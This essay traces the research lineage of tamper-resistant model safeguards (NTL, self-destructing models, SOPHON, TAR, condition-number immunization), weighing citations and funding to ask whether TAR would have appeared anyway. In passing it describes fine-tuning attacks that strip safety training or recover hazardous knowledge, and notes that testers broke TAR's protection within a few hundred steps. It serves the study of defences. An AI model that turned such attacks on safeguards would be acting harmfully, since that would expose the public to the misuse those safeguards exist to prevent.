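Wang and colleagues introduced non-transferable learning (NTL) in June 2021, and Tamirisa and colleagues released TAR in August 2024. The order of the dates doesn't show that the first led to the second. Someone who calls one a precursor of the other could mean any of three things:

- Acknowledged source: the later researchers knew the earlier work, used something from it and gave credit.
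- Parallel work: two groups reached similar methods separately.
- Later grouping: the researchers made no connection themselves, but someone else afterwards put their work under one heading.

The papers' text and reference lists are enough to sort most cases, but a citation shows only that researchers knew about a paper by the time they finished writing, perhaps because a reviewer had pointed it out. A missing citation suggests that they didn't know about the work or didn't use it, though they may have picked up its ideas from talks or conversations.

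### What the reference lists show

| Earlier work | Later work | Credit in the later paper | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, 2017 | Self-destructing models, 2022 | Basis for the method | Source |
| MAML, 2017 | SOPHON, 2024 | Inspiration for the method | Source |
| NTL, 2021 | SOPHON, 2024 | Starting point for the problem | Source |
| Self-destructing models, 2022 | SOPHON, 2024 | None | Parallel |
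| Self-destructing models, 2022 | TAR, 2024 | Prior work and comparison method | Source |
| SOPHON, 2024 | TAR, 2024 | Concurrent work and comparison method | Parallel |
| Rosati and colleagues' two papers, 2024 | TAR, 2024 | Concurrent work | Parallel |
| NTL, 2021 | TAR, 2024 | None | Later grouping |
| IMMA, 2023 | TAR, 2024 | None | Later grouping |

The evidence that an earlier line of work led to TAR is weakest for NTL. The revised version of the TAR paper lists 75 references, none of them an NTL paper, and the original probably didn't cite one either, since revisions usually add references. Henderson and colleagues list 65 references, and none is an NTL paper. The only documented link between NTL and TAR is SOPHON, which Tamirisa and colleagues describe as concurrent work. At most, this link shows that they had read a paper by people who had read about NTL.

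The link from NTL to SOPHON is much closer. Deng and colleagues cited the original NTL paper and three that followed it. They defined non-fine-tunability by adding an attacker's fine-tuning to the definition of non-transferability, and gave NTL's failure under fine-tuning as the reason for a new method. They called the result a "pioneering learning paradigm", but the reviewers who accepted the paper for a leading security conference described it as a "valuable step forward in an established field".

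SOPHON's 55 references do not include the paper on self-destructing models, although Henderson's group had released a first version 17 months earlier and presented the final version eight months earlier. Deng and colleagues wrote that they knew of no effective protection against fine-tuning for inappropriate tasks. The two methods are similar because both groups started from MAML, a method for training models to adapt quickly, and reversed its aim.

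Tamirisa and colleagues describe SOPHON as "extending this approach", meaning Henderson's, to small image classifiers and image generators. This is a fair comparison of the two methods, but it is misleading about their history, because nothing in the SOPHON paper suggests that its developers started from Henderson's method.

### How much TAR took from self-destructing models

The evidence of influence on TAR is strongest for self-destructing models. Tamirisa and colleagues cite the self-destructing models paper and explain why they replaced the loss in its training method, MLAC. They also adapted MLAC to a language model for comparison, and they cite Henderson's finding that longer simulated attacks give better protection, which agreed with their own.

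All this shows that the researchers behind TAR knew MLAC well, but not that they started from it. They write that adversarial training and meta-learning inspired TAR, and they name MAML and MLAC together as methods that it differs from. They may have changed MLAC until it worked on a large model, or they may have started from MAML, as Deng's group did, and studied MLAC afterwards. The researchers' own account of when they first read Henderson's paper would be better evidence than any reference list.

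In their acknowledgements, Tamirisa and colleagues thank Peter Henderson for useful discussions, but this is weak evidence that he helped to shape the method. They thank him in the same phrase as Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei, Nicholas Carlini and Prateek Mittal, and all five co-wrote the paper in which Qi and colleagues retested TAR and exposed its faults. The discussions were therefore probably about the retest.

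TAR also has many other sources. These are some of the works that its developers credit for particular parts:

| Part of TAR | Credited source | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Passing gradients through a step that is hard to differentiate | Straight-through estimator | 2013 |
| Simulated fine-tuning without second derivatives | First-order MAML | 2017 |
| Using many points along one simulated attack | Snapshot ensembles | 2017 |
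| Keeping internal states stable on harmless text | Representation engineering | 2023 |
| Outer-loop loss for protecting refusals | Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 2023 |
| Questions for measuring hazardous knowledge | WMDP | 2024 |

Chelsea Finn co-wrote MAML, the paper on self-destructing models and the paper that introduced DPO. Eric Mitchell and Christopher Manning worked on the last two. TAR therefore draws on work by members of Henderson's group even where it doesn't use their blocking method. By contrast, representation engineering and WMDP came partly from people who later worked on TAR, including Andy Zou, Mantas Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks.

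The oldest work on tamper resistance that Tamirisa and colleagues cite is a pair of 2020 papers on making image classifiers forget some of their training data. These papers belong to research on unlearning, not to NTL or self-destructing models. Unlearning research also produced the first phase of TAR's competitors on hazardous knowledge.

### Connections that came later

In their 2025 survey, Hong and colleagues treat SOPHON as an NTL method and list representation noising among recent NTL work. They describe defences against harmful fine-tuning of language models as "variants of the objectives of NTL". They cite neither self-destructing models nor TAR, so the survey offers no evidence about how those two methods came about.

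The survey groups methods by a general formula, the loss on the source domain minus a weighted loss on the target domain. MLAC fits this formula if the target loss is computed on the model after simulated fine-tuning. Edwards and Storkey's adversarial censoring also fits it, but dates from 2015, six years before NTL. The formula is therefore useful for comparing how methods are structured, but fitting it is not evidence that a method derives from NTL.

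Research on immunization developed separately for a while. Zheng and colleagues credit the idea to Zheng and Yeh's earlier work on image generators. They do not cite the original NTL paper, the work on self-destructing models, SOPHON, TAR or either of Rosati and colleagues' two 2024 papers, one of which had "immunization" in its title. For language models, they refer readers to a survey of harmful fine-tuning. They do cite one paper close to NTL, written by several of the people who developed non-transferable pruning, on protecting feature extractors from malicious use.

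Zheng and colleagues based their condition-number method on a different source, a penalty that Nenov and colleagues published in 2024. The penalty lowers a matrix's condition number to make neural networks more numerically stable. Zheng and colleagues used it for the permitted task and designed an opposite penalty, which raises the condition number, for the restricted task. As with the reversal of MAML, they adapted a technique meant to make training easier so that it would hinder training instead.

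Nguyen and colleagues later connected the two bodies of work by describing TAR and representation noising as model immunization and building on the condition-number theory. The shared name is reasonable, since all these methods prepare a model before release to resist harmful fine-tuning. But Nguyen and colleagues wrote after TAR's release, so their use of the name doesn't show that TAR came from the earlier work.

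### The argument that it was coming anyway

A citation shows a connection between two works. It doesn't show whether the later one would have appeared without the people who produced it. Groups concerned with AI safety had a large part in TAR, and someone sceptical of their importance could argue as follows:

1. The core algorithm existed by November 2022.
2. Academic groups were extending it before August 2024.
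3. Applying it to hazardous knowledge in a large language model did not require a safety organization.
4. So safety organizations only brought forward something that was already coming.

The first premise is well documented. MLAC already had the simulated attack and the outer loop that works against it. Henderson and colleagues published their code, which used an existing software library for the two loops. Anyone with experience in meta-learning could have continued from there.

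Henderson and colleagues also proposed next steps, which were to use larger models and stronger attackers, to test on data that the blocking had not used, and to test whether the model could still learn permitted tasks. TAR's developers did some of each. They protected a model with eight billion weights, compared with about four million in the earlier work, added LoRA to the attacks, attacked with data held out from training, and fine-tuned the protected model on economics, a permitted subject. These are natural next steps, so the overlap doesn't prove that TAR's developers were working from Henderson's list, but it does show that the direction was public.

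Deng's group apparently reinvented MLAC's approach rather than knowingly extending it, so the second premise needs correcting. This is better evidence for the sceptic than an extension would be, because if two groups found the same idea without contact, it probably didn't depend on any one group.

SOPHON also made two changes that later mattered for TAR. It left out second derivatives to save computation, and it measured the attacker's failure with a different loss from the attacker's own. Tamirisa and colleagues present the separate loss as new in their approach, but Deng and colleagues had published one for images four months earlier. A sceptic can therefore argue that an academic group had already found much of what MLAC was missing.

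Other researchers were already working on language models. Tamirisa and colleagues list five concurrent papers on protecting refusals from fine-tuning. Four were out by the end of May 2024, including Rosati and colleagues' definition of immunization from that February, and the fifth came out just after TAR. All five came from two groups, one led by Domenic Rosati and the other by Tiansheng Huang. None of them restricts hazardous knowledge in the way TAR does.

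One likely reason for this burst of work is a set of papers from 2023 showing that a little fine-tuning could remove the safety training of language models. Henderson co-wrote one of them, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Several groups trying to fix the same newly known weakness could explain why similar defences appeared within months of each other, even if none of the groups had learned from the others. This explanation is an inference from the dates and the later researchers' citations.

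The third premise is a judgement, because no document can show that another group would have taken the remaining steps. Most of the objections concern this premise.

### What still had to be done

One objection is that the core algorithm existed in 2022 but was far from a working defence for language models. Tamirisa and colleagues write that both MLAC and SOPHON needed "substantial modifications", and even the modified versions either gave weaker protection than TAR did in 2024 or ruined the model.

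Some of the remaining work was ordinary engineering. A simulated attacker needs its own optimizer, which stores extra numbers for each weight, so TAR's developers moved the defender's optimizer out of GPU memory during each attack. They also calculated the gradient after each loss measurement and added it to a running total, because keeping the intermediate results of every measurement until the end would have needed too much memory. Many university groups that train large models can solve problems like these, given time.

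The computing power could also have come from outside safety organizations. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, supplied a significant part of it, but the project also used machines at a university supercomputing centre through a programme supported by the US National Science Foundation.

The sceptic has a harder time explaining the twenty-one months between the first version of self-destructing models and TAR. If the next step was obvious, someone might have taken it sooner. Tamirisa and colleagues knew of no earlier method that made a text-generating language model robust to tampering, and reported that some people considered the problem intractable. Such a belief can keep researchers from working on a problem even when they have the tools.

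One plausible reply is that there was less reason to protect open language models in November 2022, because the best ones were much weaker and few people outside research were using them. The papers showing how easily fine-tuning removes safety training came about a year later. Measured from then, the delay before TAR was less than a year. This makes the sceptic's case more believable, but it also means the delay depended on people showing why the problem mattered, and many of those people were concerned about safety.

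### The benchmark and the attacks

A second objection is that developing TAR required not only an algorithm but also WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge that was expensive to build. At least seven of TAR's fifteen authors had worked on WMDP. Universities also took part in it, but a group without a strong interest in catastrophic misuse would have had little reason to pay for such a test.

The set of up to 26 attacks also came from TAR's developers. They chose many of the attacks early in the project and later added others that broke intermediate versions. Henderson's group had searched widely over fine-tuning settings, but only for an attacker with a small dataset and a tiny model. TAR's broad set of attacks to recover hazardous knowledge from a language model was new, though Qi and colleagues later found it too uniform.

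These contributions may have changed the direction of the research more than its timing. Rosati's and Huang's groups were protecting a model's refusals and general safety behaviour. Without WMDP, other researchers would probably have kept working on refusals, for which they already had datasets of harmful questions and answers. Tamper-resistant refusal training was clearly coming by early 2024, but the documents give much less reason to think that tamper-resistant removal of weapons-related knowledge was coming too.

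### Academic work with safety motives

The argument also assumes that academic groups and safety organizations are separate. The affiliations and support named in the papers show how much they overlap:

| Work | Authors' affiliations | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destructing models | Stanford University | An Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship for Henderson and a Knight-Hennessy fellowship for Mitchell |
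| SOPHON | Zhejiang University, Ant Group | National Natural Science Foundation of China, Ant Group |
| TAR | Center for AI Safety, Gray Swan AI, Lapis Labs, six American universities | Computing from the Center for AI Safety and university supercomputing centres |
| Condition-number immunization | Purdue University | US National Science Foundation, a Ross-Lynn research grant |

Henderson's group was academic, but the purpose of its paper was to prevent misuse. Henderson's fellowship was funded by Open Philanthropy, which has supported a great deal of AI safety research. Henderson and colleagues also compare their aim with earlier safety research on preventing an AI agent from learning to disable its off-switch. If the first premise relies on their algorithm, the algorithm can't also be counted as work that arose without safety concerns.

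The fellowship is weaker evidence of a safety motive than the paper's stated purpose. It supported Henderson as a student, and nothing in the acknowledgement shows that Open Philanthropy asked for this project or that he would have dropped it without the money. The other four authors list no support from Open Philanthropy.

Deng's group had no such funding, but it also wanted to prevent misuse. It cites a 2023 warning by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Dawn Song and others about the risks of rapid AI progress. Song later advised the TAR project. So even the group with the fewest institutional ties to safety organizations was responding partly to a public discussion that safety researchers had helped start.

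Calling TAR the work of a safety organization and SOPHON or MLAC the work of academics exaggerates the difference between them. Eleven of TAR's fifteen authors list a university affiliation, and only six list the Center for AI Safety. Rishub Tamirisa, one of the two lead authors, lists both and did part of the work as an intern at the center. The center's role was still important, since Hendrycks and Mazeika jointly advised the project and Hendrycks suggested parts of the method.

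### How long the delay might have been

If the TAR project alone had not happened, researchers would still have had WMDP, MLAC, SOPHON and Rosati's work. Deng and colleagues had already proposed applying their method to language, and representation noising had protected a model with seven billion weights against some attacks. Someone would probably have combined simulated fine-tuning with a test of hazardous knowledge fairly soon. A delay of months seems more likely than one of several years, though no document can confirm this estimate.

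The parallel work only partly supports this estimate, because each group had a different part of what TAR combined. Representation noising doesn't simulate fine-tuning, so it shows that others were pursuing the same goal but not that they were about to arrive at the same algorithm. SOPHON does simulate fine-tuning, but it had been tested only on images.

Even a year's delay might have done the public little harm, because independent testers later removed TAR's protection within a few hundred steps. An early demonstration may have been more useful as a target for criticism than as protection. Qi and colleagues could find the faults in TAR's tests only after someone had released a model to attack, and later benchmarks used TAR for comparison. If another group had released a similar defence a year later, that criticism would probably have come later too.

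If the Center for AI Safety had not existed, WMDP might not have existed either, or might have arrived later in another form. Rosati's and Huang's groups could still have developed defences for refusals, and Deng's could have extended SOPHON to text. But progress on hazardous knowledge would have depended on someone else building a test for it. The delay could have been much longer, and in this case the parallel papers give little evidence of how long.

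Without concern about misuse, most of this work, including MLAC and SOPHON, would have lacked its original motive. Commercial interest would have remained, and it did lead some researchers to the same technical problem, such as Ding and colleagues with non-transferable pruning. Businesses might therefore have paid for models that resist fine-tuning. They would have had less reason to remove knowledge of how to transmit a virus from a language model, since few companies sell that knowledge or lose money when someone else uses it.
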